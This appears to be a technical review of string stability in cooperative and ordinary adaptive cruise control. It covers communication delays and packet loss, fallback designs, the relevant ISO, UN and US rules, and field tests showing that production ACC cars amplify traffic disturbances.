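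These formulas assume a constant delay, but real delays vary from message to message. *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (Aguilera, Jaque and colleagues, 2026) treats the delay as random. The following vehicles keep a time gap of 0.6 seconds and hold the last value received until the next one arrives. An earlier method, based only on the worst case, could prove string stability for delays of up to 26 milliseconds. The new proof also accounts for how often each delay occurs, and covers delays spread evenly between 0 and 55 milliseconds. It cannot cover any distribution that includes delays above 238 milliseconds.

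Aguilera and colleagues then simulated 15 followers, with 100 runs for each delay pattern. Delays spread evenly up to 180 milliseconds didn't meet the proof's condition, but the string still damped disturbances. Delays spread up to 500 milliseconds made the string unstable. A regulator who accepted only proven delays would reject some links that work. A limit on the maximum delay alone would also be crude, because the proof covers one pattern with a maximum of 180 milliseconds and an average of 34, but not a constant delay of 180.

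The guarantee has two weaknesses for approval purposes. It covers only the average energy over all possible delays, so the string may still amplify a disturbance on a particular occasion. The proof also assumes that each delay is independent of the one before and that every message eventually arrives. A lorry blocking the signal for several seconds would violate both assumptions.

### Lost packets

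*Impact of Packet Loss on CACC String Stability Performance*, by Lei, van Eenennaam, Ploeg and colleagues, was an early study of the effect of lost messages. *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (2020) later showed that, averaged over many runs, a string with random losses behaves like a string without losses, with each random term replaced by its expected value, which makes the effect easy to calculate. If a lost message contributes nothing to the command, f in the example is multiplied by the probability of receiving a message.

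With f = 0.8, a loss rate of 10 per cent raises the smallest time gap from 0.61 to 0.82 seconds. The gap is 1.02 seconds at 20 per cent and 1.58 at 50 per cent. A car can measure its reception rate, so it could lengthen its gap as the link gets worse. A longer gap reduces road capacity, as *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) notes after simulating strings of 5 to 25 vehicles with loss rates of up to 60 per cent. Strings that kept a constant distance performed worse under these losses than those that kept a constant time gap.

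The follower can hold the last value it received instead of treating a missing one as zero. This works well when a single packet is lost, because acceleration changes little in a tenth of a second, but it can be dangerous in a longer outage. If the last message reported an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and the leader then settled at a steady speed, the follower would keep adding 0.8 to its command. The feedback would cancel this only once the car was 8 metres too close, more than half of a 15-metre gap.

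Massow and colleagues mention a better method, the prediction buffer. The leader sends its current acceleration along with those it plans for the next short period, and the follower uses the plan if the next message is missing. But emergency braking is unplanned, so the buffer would then contain the wrong values.

### Outages and false messages

The follower has to decide how many consecutive missing messages count as an outage. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann note that communication errors are usually transient, so a car may declare a link failed too early. Suppose a car is sent ten messages a second and loses 10 per cent of them at random. If it declared an outage after three consecutive losses, it would do so falsely about 32 times an hour. A threshold of five would reduce this to about once every three hours, but detection would take half a second. Real losses tend to come in bursts, which would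 make false alarms more frequent at either threshold.

A false message is harder to detect because it arrives on time and in the right format. In its analysis of random losses, *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* assumes that every message received contains accurate acceleration information, so its bound does not apply to false messages. A digital signature can confirm who sent a message but not whether the sender's accelerometer works. An accurate message may also come from the wrong car, such as one in the next lane. Massow and colleagues suggest that cars could prevent this by displaying an identity code in their rear lights for the follower's camera to read.

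In the example, a false message can cause a collision. Suppose the leader is driving at a steady 25 metres per second, but its messages give an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The follower adds 1.6 metres per second squared to its commanded acceleration and, according to the equations, hits the leader after 7.6 seconds.

The radar provides enough information to prevent this. A car actually accelerating at that rate would gain half a metre per second in a quarter of a second, and the radar would show no gain. A check that tolerates a discrepancy of half a metre per second would catch this error almost at once. An error of 0.2 metres per second squared would take 2.5 seconds to catch, but would shorten the gap by less than 2 metres even if it continued. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* cites an attack-detection design for CACC based on an "unknown input observer",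 an estimator that uses a model of the vehicle and doesn't need every input. The worst case for any such check is a message that reports no braking when the leader is braking hard. The follower then has to rely on radar, as in an outage, but without having detected a fault.

### A braking sum

Simple arithmetic can show whether two cars collide in an emergency stop. Both travel at speed v, the leader brakes at b₁ until it stops, and the follower brakes at b₂ after a delay of δ. If the follower's brakes are no stronger than the leader's, the gap it needs is

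v · δ + v²/(2b₂) − v²/(2b₁)

If both cars brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel, and the cars avoid a collision only if the delay is no longer than the time gap. At 25 metres per second with a 15-metre gap, the follower can start braking at most 0.6 seconds after the leader.

Two cars can rarely brake equally hard. If the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the follower can manage only 5, a delay of 0.2 seconds requires a gap of 5 + 62.5 − 52.1 = 15.4 metres. The gap is only 15 metres, so the follower hits the leader at about 2 metres per second, even with a working radio. If the follower could brake at no more than 4.6, it would hit the leader even with no delay. A short gap therefore requires information about the other car's brakes as well as its acceleration, or a standstill distance large enough to cover the difference in braking.

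Without radio, the delay is much longer. Shladover and colleagues give 1.5 seconds for a car with ordinary ACC. If both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the follower needs a gap of 37.5 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of 15 metres, it hits the leader 2.4 seconds after the leader starts braking, at a closing speed of 9 metres per second. A dedicated emergency-braking system might react sooner, but it would have to start braking within 0.6 seconds to prevent the collision.

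Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, simulated a link that loses some messages but not all. Ten vehicles that respond slowly (with a lag of 1.5 seconds) travel at 30 metres per second with a time gap of 0.6 seconds, and the first brakes suddenly. The vehicles start 4.7 metres closer together than their set gap. All the controller settings tested guarantee string stability when the link is perfect, but when seven messages were lost after each one received, some of the settings, though not all, led to a collision.

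In another test, Chen and Cetinkaya ran two of the settings 10,000 times each with 80 per cent of messages lost at random. With the safer setting, the smallest gap in a typical run was more than 8 metres, but a few runs ended in a collision. An approval test with twenty runs could easily have missed those collisions. With a third setting, the margin fell sharply once losses exceeded 70 per cent, and at 82 per cent the smallest gap was zero in about a quarter of runs. The sharp fall is probably because long streaks of lost messages become much more common in this range. The chance that six given consecutive messages are all lost, leaving 0.6 seconds without an update, is under 2 per cent at a loss rate of 50 per cent and 26 per cent at a rate of 80 per cent.

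Some safety studies omit packet loss and delay. *Assessing the safety benefits of CACC+ based coordination* (2024), for example, leaves them to future work. It evaluates emergency braking by the probability of a collision, the expected number of collisions and the speed at impact, which are sensible criteria for an approval test.

### Falling back in steps

Designers usually plan several levels of fallback, so that a car gives up only as much performance as the fault requires. *A Fault-Tolerant Controller Manager for Platooning Simulation* (Hasan, Al Ahad and colleagues) describes such "degradation cascades", in which a supervising program chooses the operating mode. ISO 20035 defines its own modes for CACC, which the next section covers.

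The mildest fallback replaces the missing message with an estimate of the leader's acceleration. Ploeg and colleagues developed this method in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). The radar measures the leader's speed relative to the follower, and adding the follower's own speed gives the leader's speed. Calculating acceleration directly from changes in that speed would magnify errors in the radar signal, so a filter combines the measurements with a statistical model of how cars usually accelerate.

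Filtering takes time, so the estimate is always somewhat out of date. For their controller, Ploeg and colleagues reported a smallest string-stable time gap of 0.25 seconds with radio, 1.23 seconds with the estimate and 3.16 seconds with plain ACC. Their experiments confirmed that using the estimate damps disturbances better than plain ACC. A car following at a time gap of 0.6 seconds when it loses its link is too close to be string-stable with the estimate, but at 25 metres per second it has to drop back only 16 metres, compared with 64 metres for plain ACC.

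The next step is to widen the gap. In the example, changing T at once from 0.6 to 2.4 seconds would create a gap error of 45 metres, and the controller would brake at 4.5 metres per second squared on an open road. A careful design increases the target gap gradually. If the follower slows by 2 metres per second, at a gentle 0.5 metres per second squared, and later speeds up again at the same rate, opening the extra 45 metres takes about 26 seconds. *Fault tolerancy in cooperative adaptive cruise control* proposes that the car continuously use whatever sensor data it has to calculate a safe distance, so that the target gap depends on the actual fault.

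If the estimate is also unreliable, the car reverts to ordinary ACC. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) describes Safety Reinforced CACC, a design that detects a communication failure and switches automatically. An abrupt switch can cause a jolt. If the leader is braking at 3 metres per second squared when the feed-forward disappears, the example's command instantly changes by 2.4. *Control reconfiguration for cooperative adaptive cruise control ensuring safety and comfort* describes a way to avoid this jump by mixing the outputs of several controllers and shifting the weights between them.

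Reverting to ACC doesn't necessarily restore string stability. Korbmacher and colleagues give 1.1 to 2.2 seconds as the typical range of ACC time gaps, and the example car amplifies some disturbances at every setting in that range. An engineer can calculate this amplification in advance for a hand-written law, because setting f to zero leaves a known controller. A neural network that takes the radio message as one input among several has no separate term to remove, so its behaviour without the message needs its own analysis.

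Fallback has been studied less than normal operation. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* calls the work on it limited, and notes that some predictive controllers account for delays but not for a complete loss of communication. It proposes a separate controller for sudden braking, which uses a laser distance sensor and runs in parallel with the ordinary one. This addresses the car's reaction time without radio, which is the main weakness in the braking calculation.

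The driver is the last resort, but *Fault tolerancy in cooperative adaptive cruise control* states that CACC cannot rely on the driver as a backup, and Hasan, Al Ahad and colleagues point out that vehicles in a platoon would collide long before a backup driver could act. The braking calculation supports this. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at a 15-metre gap has the same collision as the ACC car, even if the warning and the leader's brake lights come on together. A driver can usefully take over once the gap is longer, so the car should widen the gap before handing over.

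### Who bears the risk

Until the gap is long enough for radar alone, the follower is safe only if its leader doesn't brake hard. The faster the follower slows down, the shorter this period is, because slowing down both widens the gap and reduces the distance the follower needs to stop. If the example car slows gently, by 2 metres per second as above, it takes about 8 seconds to reach a state from which it could stop safely, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and brakes equal to the leader's. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead, it takes less than 2 seconds.

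The faster option transfers some of the risk to the cars behind. This is manageable if only one transmitter has failed, because the cars further back still receive messages and can slow down along with the car that lost its link. It is much worse if jamming, a congested channel or a stretch of road without coverage cuts off the whole string, because every follower has to open its own gap at the same time. If each slows at 0.5 metres per second squared relative to the car ahead, the seventh follower has to brake at 3.5, and after four seconds it is travelling at 11 metres per second (40 km/h) on a motorway. At 2 metres per second squared per car, the seventh would have to brake at 14, which is beyond any ordinary car. The whole string can therefore use only the gentle option, and even that creates a hazard for drivers approaching from behind, who have no CACC and don't know that a link has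 failed.

Responsibility for a lost radio link is divided among people who don't all share the risk. The driver of the following car is legally in charge and chose the short gap, but can't react in time to make it safe. The fault may be in the transmitter of the car ahead, which another company built and another person maintains. A manufacturer can show an approval authority how its car responds when messages stop, but it can't guarantee that other cars will keep sending them. The authority therefore has to treat outages as normal events and check whether the following car can avoid a crash if one begins just as the car ahead brakes.

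A manufacturer could meet that requirement by keeping the time gap at least as long as the car's reaction time without radio, plus a margin for unequal brakes. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, this minimum gap would give up most of the extra road capacity that justified CACC, although the radio would still make traffic smoother. With a sensor-based braking system that reacts in half a second, a gap of 0.6 seconds would be just long enough for cars with equal brakes.

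## What the standards and vehicle rules require

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a carmaker to show that a CACC car is string stable before selling it. ISO's CACC standard is voluntary and includes no test for string stability. The closest thing to a legal requirement is one clause in a United Nations regulation, but that clause applies to a different class of driver-assistance system and sets no limit on how much a disturbance may grow. The two documents cover loss of the radio link slightly more fully, with a fault test in the ISO standard and general rules on failures in the UN regulation.

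### The CACC standard

ISO 20035:2019 is only 16 pages long. Its contents list divides the tests for cars that exchange messages with other cars into three groups. One group checks the range of the radio. Another checks whether the car can identify which lane a transmitting vehicle is in and how far ahead it is, which guards against acting on messages from the wrong car. The third covers the car's operating modes. Testers check the change from ACC to a "follow" mode and from ACC to a "close-follow" mode. They also have another vehicle cut in, which should make the car drop from close-follow to follow, and run a "fault scenario test".

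The listed tests cover only what a single car detects and which mode it enters. None is specifically about string stability, even though the standard's introduction lists "significant damping of traffic flow disturbances" among the benefits of CACC. The standard may address string stability under a more general heading, such as the one on the car's response.

The fault test may cover a lost radio link, although its title would fit a blocked radar equally well. If the messages stop while both cars are cruising steadily, the test shows whether the car changes mode, but not whether it would avoid a crash if the link failed while the leader was braking.

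ISO reviewed the standard in 2024 and confirmed it without changes. It began a project to amend the standard that November and released a draft amendment in April 2026, with public comment open until 20 July. The draft's title only repeats the standard's, so it does not show whether the amendment adds a string-stability test.

### Standards for ACC, trucks and messages

ISO 20035 builds on ISO 15622, the standard for ordinary ACC. ISO says the 2010 edition of ISO 15622 contains a basic control strategy, driver-interface elements, minimum requirements for diagnostics and reaction to failure, and performance tests. The tests check whether the car detects a vehicle at a distance, picks the correct vehicle out of two and keeps following on a bend. Korbmacher and colleagues give the standard's recommended time gaps as 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

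A car's string stability within this range depends on its gains. In the ACC law from the earlier section, with k₁ = 0.1, a car following at 0.8 seconds needs a k₂ of at least 1.21 to pass the energy test. At 2.2 seconds, a k₂ of 0.35 is enough.

The documents written specifically for platooning are not law. ISO 4272, published in 2022, sets functional and operational requirements for truck platooning systems. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a non-binding technical report on CACC in 2019 to inform later standards. SAE International, the American engineering society, has a project, J2945/6, on performance requirements for CACC and platooning, within a family of standards on the messages vehicles send each other. ENSEMBLE, an EU-funded project involving Europe's large truck makers, wrote and road-tested a specification that lets trucks of different brands platoon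 together.

Common message rules matter for string stability, even without a test for it. If a follower is designed to use the leader's commanded acceleration but the leader sends its measured acceleration, the follower gets the information late, delayed by the time the leader's brakes take to respond. The pair could then amplify disturbances even if each car works as its maker intended.

### The American test framework

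The US Department of Transportation has a detailed public procedure for testing a string of CACC cars. Tiernan, Richardson and colleagues developed it for the Federal Highway Administration and describe it in *Test and Evaluation of Vehicle Platooning Proof-of-Concept Based on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise* (2017). A notice at the front of the report states that the report is not a standard, specification or regulation.

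The testing has five phases. Engineers first draft the scenarios, then rehearse the procedures in two rounds called "test-the-test". They then do a dry run before measuring the system's final performance. Conditions get harder over time, from normal driving on a closed track to complex scenarios and public roads.

On the track, the cars perform four manoeuvres:

- form the platoon
- hold a constant time gap while the speed varies
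- hold a constant speed while the time gap varies
- dissolve the platoon

The testers measure how accurately and steadily each car holds its time gap, speed and acceleration, and how long it takes to respond and then to settle.

In July 2016, five Cadillac SRX cars ran the first rehearsal on a 7.2-kilometre track in Maryland. In some runs, the lead car slowed from 60 to 45 miles per hour and then sped up again. When the followers used ACC, peak braking and acceleration grew clearly towards the back of the string. With CACC, the peaks grew a great deal between the lead car and the first follower, but only a little after that. A test that compared only the followers with each other would have missed most of that growth.

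The measurements can therefore reveal string instability, but the procedure sets no pass mark. The 2016 procedures also covered only normal driving, and none of the four manoeuvres involves a failed radio link.

The rehearsal exposed two problems that an approval test would have to solve. The dedicated acceleration sensors were so noisy and biased that Tiernan and colleagues discarded their readings and calculated acceleration from satellite-based speed data. The lead car also changed speed much more abruptly under its experimental CACC controller than under the production ACC, so the groups of following cars did not all face the same disturbance. An approval procedure has to specify the lead car's exact speed profile, or two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same car.

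### UN Regulations 157 and 171

UN vehicle regulations have legal force in the countries that choose to apply them, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first to deal with automated driving. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's intervention. In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control on motorway*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) examined the original version, which covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and found no requirement or test for string stability.

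That version does set a minimum time gap, which rises from 1.0 second at walking pace to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that these gaps are close to those they measured in commercial ACC cars, which amplified disturbances. Later amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. A supplement adopted in 2025 mainly concerns lane changes and terminology, according to the *UN R157* (2025) entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules.

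Regulation 171 mentions string instability, but it covers Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS), which steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. CACC as ISO defines it controls only speed, so it falls outside the regulation unless the carmaker combines it with steering assistance.

The clause appears in UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), from the UN commission that hosts the vehicle-rules forum. It applies only to systems that can start manoeuvres such as lane changes themselves, or that stop asking the driver to keep hands on the wheel. When another car cuts in or the car ahead brakes and disrupts the following distance, the system must restore it using "strategies aiming to address significant string instability". The forum adopted the proposal with amendments in 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises one of the proposal's purposes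 as "ensuring maintaining string stability", which is stronger than the proposal's wording supports.

The regulation's official text on EUR-Lex explains three strengths of requirement. A system that "shall" do something has to do it in every relevant test. One that "shall aim to" do something may sometimes fall short because of circumstances. The phrase "shall be designed to" marks requirements that an assessor can check more easily from the design than from performance. Under the string-instability clause, the system "shall" restore the distance, but its strategies only have to aim to address the instability.

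A carmaker therefore needs a strategy, but the clause doesn't define "significant" or name a measure. One manufacturer might decide that growth of 10 per cent per car is tolerable, and another might allow only 2 per cent. Over twenty cars, a disturbance would grow by a factor of 6.7 under the first limit and 1.5 under the second. The drafting task force had a paper on the subject, *String-stability requirements for DCAS vehicles*, but the proposal's clause contains no numerical limit.

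The preceding clause requires anticipatory behaviour that keeps the car's movements stable and small. To demonstrate this, the car must avoid a collision when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane, and when the vehicle ahead slows down. These scenarios test collision safety but not string stability.

The UNECE regulation handles time gaps mostly by having the car inform the driver. It requires the system to help the driver keep the distance set by national traffic rules. A car or van meets this requirement if it permanently displays the current gap setting, or if it tells the driver at the first activation after starting up that the setting is below 2 seconds. A carmaker can therefore offer a short gap as long as the driver knows about it.

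The rules on failures are more demanding. The system must detect faults that affect its safe operation, warn the driver and end its assistance safely, reducing it gradually where that is safe. The manufacturer must also ensure that the driver can control the car after a failure. None of these rules mentions radio messages, but a DCAS that used them to follow the vehicle ahead closely would have to comply. At a time gap of 0.6 seconds, a driver couldn't take over in time, so the manufacturer would need an automatic fallback to satisfy the assessor.

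GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) lists 61 contracting parties that applied Regulation 171 in 2025. A draft act published by the Council of the EU would add the regulation to the UN regulations listed in EU type-approval law. A new series of amendments, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), went forward for a vote in June 2026 and includes provisions on safe following distance. During the drafting, China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's chair replied that each new series adds uses and does not correct safety deficiencies in the previous one.

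EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, so it doesn't apply to CACC. It requires these vehicles to adapt to the surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow. A string-unstable car arguably breaks that rule, but the rule sets no limit on amplification, so an authority would struggle to refuse approval on that ground.

### The proposal to make string stability mandatory

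Ciuffo and colleagues want regulators to require string stability of ACC and of all future automated vehicles. Several of them work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though they write in their own names. Manufacturers could choose how to meet the requirement, such as by lengthening the minimum time gap, making the car respond faster or having it react to several vehicles ahead. In a talk the same year, Ciuffo (2021) said the reasons why cars on the road still amplify disturbances include the absence of any regulatory requirement and the lack of radio communication in production cars.

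The legal obstacle is that regulators treat ACC as a comfort feature that the driver is responsible for supervising. Ciuffo and colleagues say that it therefore "escapes international regulation related to vehicle safety". A carmaker can sell it without showing an authority how it follows other cars.

Comfort is also the main practical objection. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that manufacturers prioritize individual comfort and smooth driving, which makes their systems slow to respond. Faster responses would make the car react more sharply to every change ahead. But the slow response that keeps the buyer comfortable makes drivers further back brake harder. Buyers have little reason to pay for a benefit to strangers, so competition between carmakers is unlikely to solve the problem.

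Cost is harder to assess, because extra radios or sensors would add to the price of each car but some designs may need neither. In *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) propose using the car's radar to monitor two vehicles ahead instead of one. They report that this is enough for string stability without radio in a wide range of scenarios.

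Testing costs money too. Five cycles of the example car's worst oscillation, at 108 km/h, need more than four kilometres of track.

The objection about longer gaps is stronger. If the maker of the example car met the requirement by raising the car's time gap from 1.2 to 2.39 seconds, a lane's steady capacity at 108 km/h would fall from about 2,630 to 1,410 cars an hour. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into longer gaps.

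Measurements by Ciuffo and colleagues weaken this objection somewhat. In one comparison at 40 km/h, the lead car briefly slowed by 20 km/h. Before the slowdown, traffic flow at the shortest gap setting was about 2,000 vehicles an hour, similar to that of human drivers. At that setting, flow was 407 vehicles an hour lower while the cars were speeding up again than while they were slowing down. The difference was 106 at the medium setting and 4 at the longest. After the disturbance, flow at the shortest setting was therefore about the same as at the medium one. Flow was consistently lowest at the longest setting, so a rule that only required long gaps would waste road space. Ciuffo and colleagues think a critical gap may exist that provides both string stability and acceptable flow.

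They also concede that string stability is hard to verify in all driving conditions. On their hilly test course, even the longest gap setting did not prevent disturbances from growing. Certification on a flat track would therefore provide little evidence of string stability on such a road.

Regulators could avoid part of this difficulty by mandating a minimum time gap, which an inspector can check with two cars. But the same minimum would apply to fast-responding and slow-responding cars, which would remove the incentive to build the faster ones. A limit on amplification would be fairer and would reward better engineering, if the rule specified the test speeds, gap settings, slopes and disturbances. None of the objections justifies leaving "significant" undefined in Regulation 171, where regulators have already accepted that string instability is their concern.

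### American law

No US federal safety standard covers how a car with ACC or CACC follows another vehicle, so manufacturers can self-certify without meeting a string-stability requirement. NHTSA could still order a recall if a system's behaviour amounted to a safety defect. Recalls work best when investigators can trace harm to one model, but a traffic wave that grows through ten cars of different makes is hard to attribute to any of them.

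Federal law doesn't require the radio either. In 2017 NHTSA proposed requiring all new light vehicles to carry equipment for exchanging messages, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. The car ahead of a CACC car may therefore transmit nothing.

State laws on following distance apply to drivers. The usual rule forbids following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent" for the speed, the traffic and the road. A police officer or court would have to decide whether a driver using CACC at a 0.6-second gap met that standard. Some states also set minimum distances for heavy vehicles. California requires trucks outside built-up areas to stay at least 300 feet (91 metres) behind one another, or 3.7 seconds at 25 metres per second.

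Several states have made exceptions for connected vehicles. Georgia exempts every vehicle behind the leader in a coordinated platoon from its following-distance rule, and Texas allows a connected braking system to help the driver keep a sufficient distance. These changes remove a legal barrier to short gaps but do not require a string-stability test.

### Learned software

ISO 20035 lists no separate tests for learned controllers, and UNECE describes Regulation 171 as technologically neutral. A neural network therefore faces the same track tests as a hand-written formula. A few track results can confirm a formula's gains but may reveal little about how a network responds to disturbances that weren't tested. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and the new UN rules on automated driving address learned components more directly.

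Existing rules are stricter about changes after approval. According to a text on AI in vehicles from GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not keep learning on the road. A retrained network is a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment, and the manufacturer has to distribute it under UN Regulation 156, on software updates. This approach suits networks that stay fixed after training but leaves little room for controllers that adapt while driving.

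The table compares the two ISO cruise-control standards, the American framework and the main vehicle rules.

| Document | Legal status | String-stability test | Link-loss test | Learned software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 20035:2019 (CACC) | Voluntary | None listed | Fault scenario test, fault not specified in its title | No separate tests listed |
| ISO 15622 (ACC) | Voluntary | None; recommends a range of time gaps | Not applicable, as ACC uses no radio | Same track tests as other software |
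| US test framework (2017) | Research report, not binding | Measures growth along five cars, no pass mark | None in the 2016 procedures | Same track tests as other software |
| UN Regulation 157, original version | Binding where countries apply it | None; sets minimum time gaps | None specific to radio | Retrained version needs new assessment |
| UN Regulation 171, 01 series | Binding where countries apply it | None; some systems need "strategies" | None specific to radio; general failure rules | Retrained version needs new assessment |
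| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for fully automated vehicles | No limit; avoid disrupting traffic flow | General failure rules | Retrained version needs new assessment |
| US federal safety standards | Binding, manufacturer self-certifies | None | None | No standard for learned cruise control |

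## String stability measured in real cars

Carmakers keep their ACC code secret, so outside researchers treat the car as a black box. They control the vehicle ahead, record how the car responds and infer its string stability. Most production systems tested this way amplify disturbances, especially at short gap settings.

### Testing a controller from the outside

The basic test needs only two cars. The lead car drives through a set series of speeds, usually on its own cruise control, while the test car follows with ACC on. Satellite receivers record both cars' positions and speeds up to ten times a second. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) reports 18 such tests on a 2015 electric luxury car, using nine speed profiles at the shortest and longest gap settings.

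Gunter and colleagues then fitted a model, assuming that the car obeys the ACC law from the section on string stability, with two gains, a time gap and a standstill distance. A computer feeds the leader's recorded speed into this law and adjusts the four numbers until the simulated follower moves as much like the real one as possible. The fitted gains and time gap then go into the transfer function, so researchers can calculate the response even to slow oscillations that would need a very long track to test. The calculated response applies to the real car only as far as the model behaves like it.

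The model of the 2015 car was string unstable at both settings. In simulation it still damped some disturbances, even in strings of up to 15 cars.

### Seven models from 2018

In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020) extended the method to seven 2018 models from two makes, all widely available in the United States. They recorded more than 1,200 miles (1,900 km) of driving. The lead car stepped through speeds from 35 to 75 miles per hour, holding most of them for a minute. It also alternated between 55 and 49 miles per hour, and between 55 and 45, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In other tests, it slowed suddenly by 6 to 20 miles per hour for five seconds at a time.

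The researchers added a sensing delay to the model. They ran the fitting program 100 times for each car from different starting values, because a single run can produce a poor fit. All seven cars came out string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

The study's preprint, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), lists fitted values for each car. The table below puts them into the condition derived earlier, k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2. Each car's score is the left-hand side, and 2 or more is a pass. The calculation leaves out the sensing delay, and including it would lower every score. The time gaps look short because the model adds a standstill distance of 5 to 15 metres.

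| Car | Time gap, shortest setting | Score | Time gap, longest setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full-size sedan | 0.82 s | 0.59 | 2.05 s | 0.74 |
| B, compact sedan | 0.73 s | 0.30 | 2.02 s | 0.56 |
| C, hybrid hatchback | 0.91 s | 0.51 | 1.99 s | 0.67 |
| D, compact SUV | 0.54 s | 0.32 | 1.85 s | 0.89 |
| E, compact SUV | 1.13 s | 0.44 | 1.79 s | 0.68 |
| F, mid-size SUV | 0.70 s | 0.30 | 1.73 s | 0.69 |
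| G, full-size SUV | 0.55 s | 0.30 | 1.76 s | 0.60 |

Every car scores higher at its longest time-gap setting, but none reaches half the score it needs. For the published version, Gunter and colleagues refitted the models to more of the data. A car that combined the highest gains and the longest time gap from that version would still score only 1.6.

They then tested the prediction with a real string of cars. Seven identical sedans of type A, all on the shortest gap setting, followed a modified Ford Escape Hybrid that could execute speed commands precisely. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The seventh fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its ACC, which switched off and returned control to the driver during the hardest braking in the string. The 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, or by about 23 per cent per car. (Korbmacher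 and colleagues give the final drop as 19 mph, but that is the amount added.)

The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 30 miles per hour, which corresponds to the drop in speed growing by about 19 per cent from each car to the next. That growth rate was four percentage points too low, which was enough for the model to fail to predict the shutdown.

### What a fitted model can miss

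The platoon test suggests that the method can understate instability. In other cases, it is less certain whether the car is unstable at all. Stern, Gunter and Work, in *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability*, refitted the model of the 2015 electric car, this time allowing only string-stable values. At the shortest gap setting, the error in the simulated speed rose by 26 per cent. At the longest, it rose by only 7 per cent, although the fitted values had to change a great deal. The recordings are therefore strong evidence of instability at the shortest gap but much weaker evidence at the longest.

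The fitted numbers are also less reliable than the conclusion about string stability. Car A's gain on speed differences was 0.338 in the preprint, but the highest value for any car in the published version is 0.293. A longer delay and a stronger gain can produce much the same motion as a shorter delay and a weaker gain, so the fitting program may return either. *On-Road Testing to Characterize Speed-Following Behavior in Production Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a partial remedy, tuning the speed, gap and delay parts of the equations separately with dedicated tests.

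Some behaviour doesn't fit the equation. The hybrid, car C, braked well but accelerated modestly, while the model treats braking and acceleration alike. The model's error in the gap was 8.45 metres, or about 12 per cent, in the speed-dip tests at the shortest setting.

*A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) points out that the usual models also leave out ordinary cruise control, which a production car switches to when it has no vehicle to follow. In a test by AA4CC, a control-engineering group in Prague, the leader slowed from 60 to 50 km/h and accelerated again about five seconds later. Cars near the back dropped to 30 km/h and then sped up to about 80, the cruising speed their drivers had set. A model that covers only following doesn't cap the car's speed at the driver's setting, so it could predict an even larger overshoot.

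These gaps would matter more for a learned controller. A hand-written ACC law probably resembles the fitted equation, which is why four or five numbers can describe it so well. A neural network may not resemble it, so passing a black-box test would be weak evidence of string stability for a car that uses one, though failing would still count against the car.

### European tracks and public roads

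Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested strings of different cars. In 2018 Makridis and colleagues estimated that ACC takes about as long to respond as a human driver. They later tested five cars from four manufacturers at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden. Korbmacher and colleagues report that the measured response times were 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. The string was clearly unstable. Ciuffo and colleagues confirmed the instability with ten cars at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary.

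The AstaZero response times are longer than the sensing delays of 0.1 to 1.0 seconds that Gunter and colleagues fitted, but the two figures measure different things. A car with fast sensors still changes speed late if its gains are weak, because it brakes noticeably only after a sizeable error has built up.

Makridis and colleagues published recordings from five campaigns as the OpenACC database. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) counts 22 commercial ACC cars in it. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, short time gaps led to unstable behaviour in these data, and longer ones promoted stability. The seven American cars showed the same tendency, but even their longest settings were too short for stability.

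*Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) used the Swedish and Hungarian recordings to estimate amplification without first fitting a car-following law. It split each string into pairs of cars and compared the energy of each follower's disturbance with the energy of its leader's. It again found ACC to be unstable, with the highest amplification near the front of the string. This method avoids the assumptions of a fitted law, but it can only measure the disturbances that occurred during the test.

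The same analysis found that 87.5 per cent of the estimates for manual driving were string stable, but this doesn't settle whether ACC is worse than human drivers. In a Japanese experiment, 22 human drivers on a circular track started at a uniform speed and soon produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues say that unstable ACC could still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, and left that comparison to future work.

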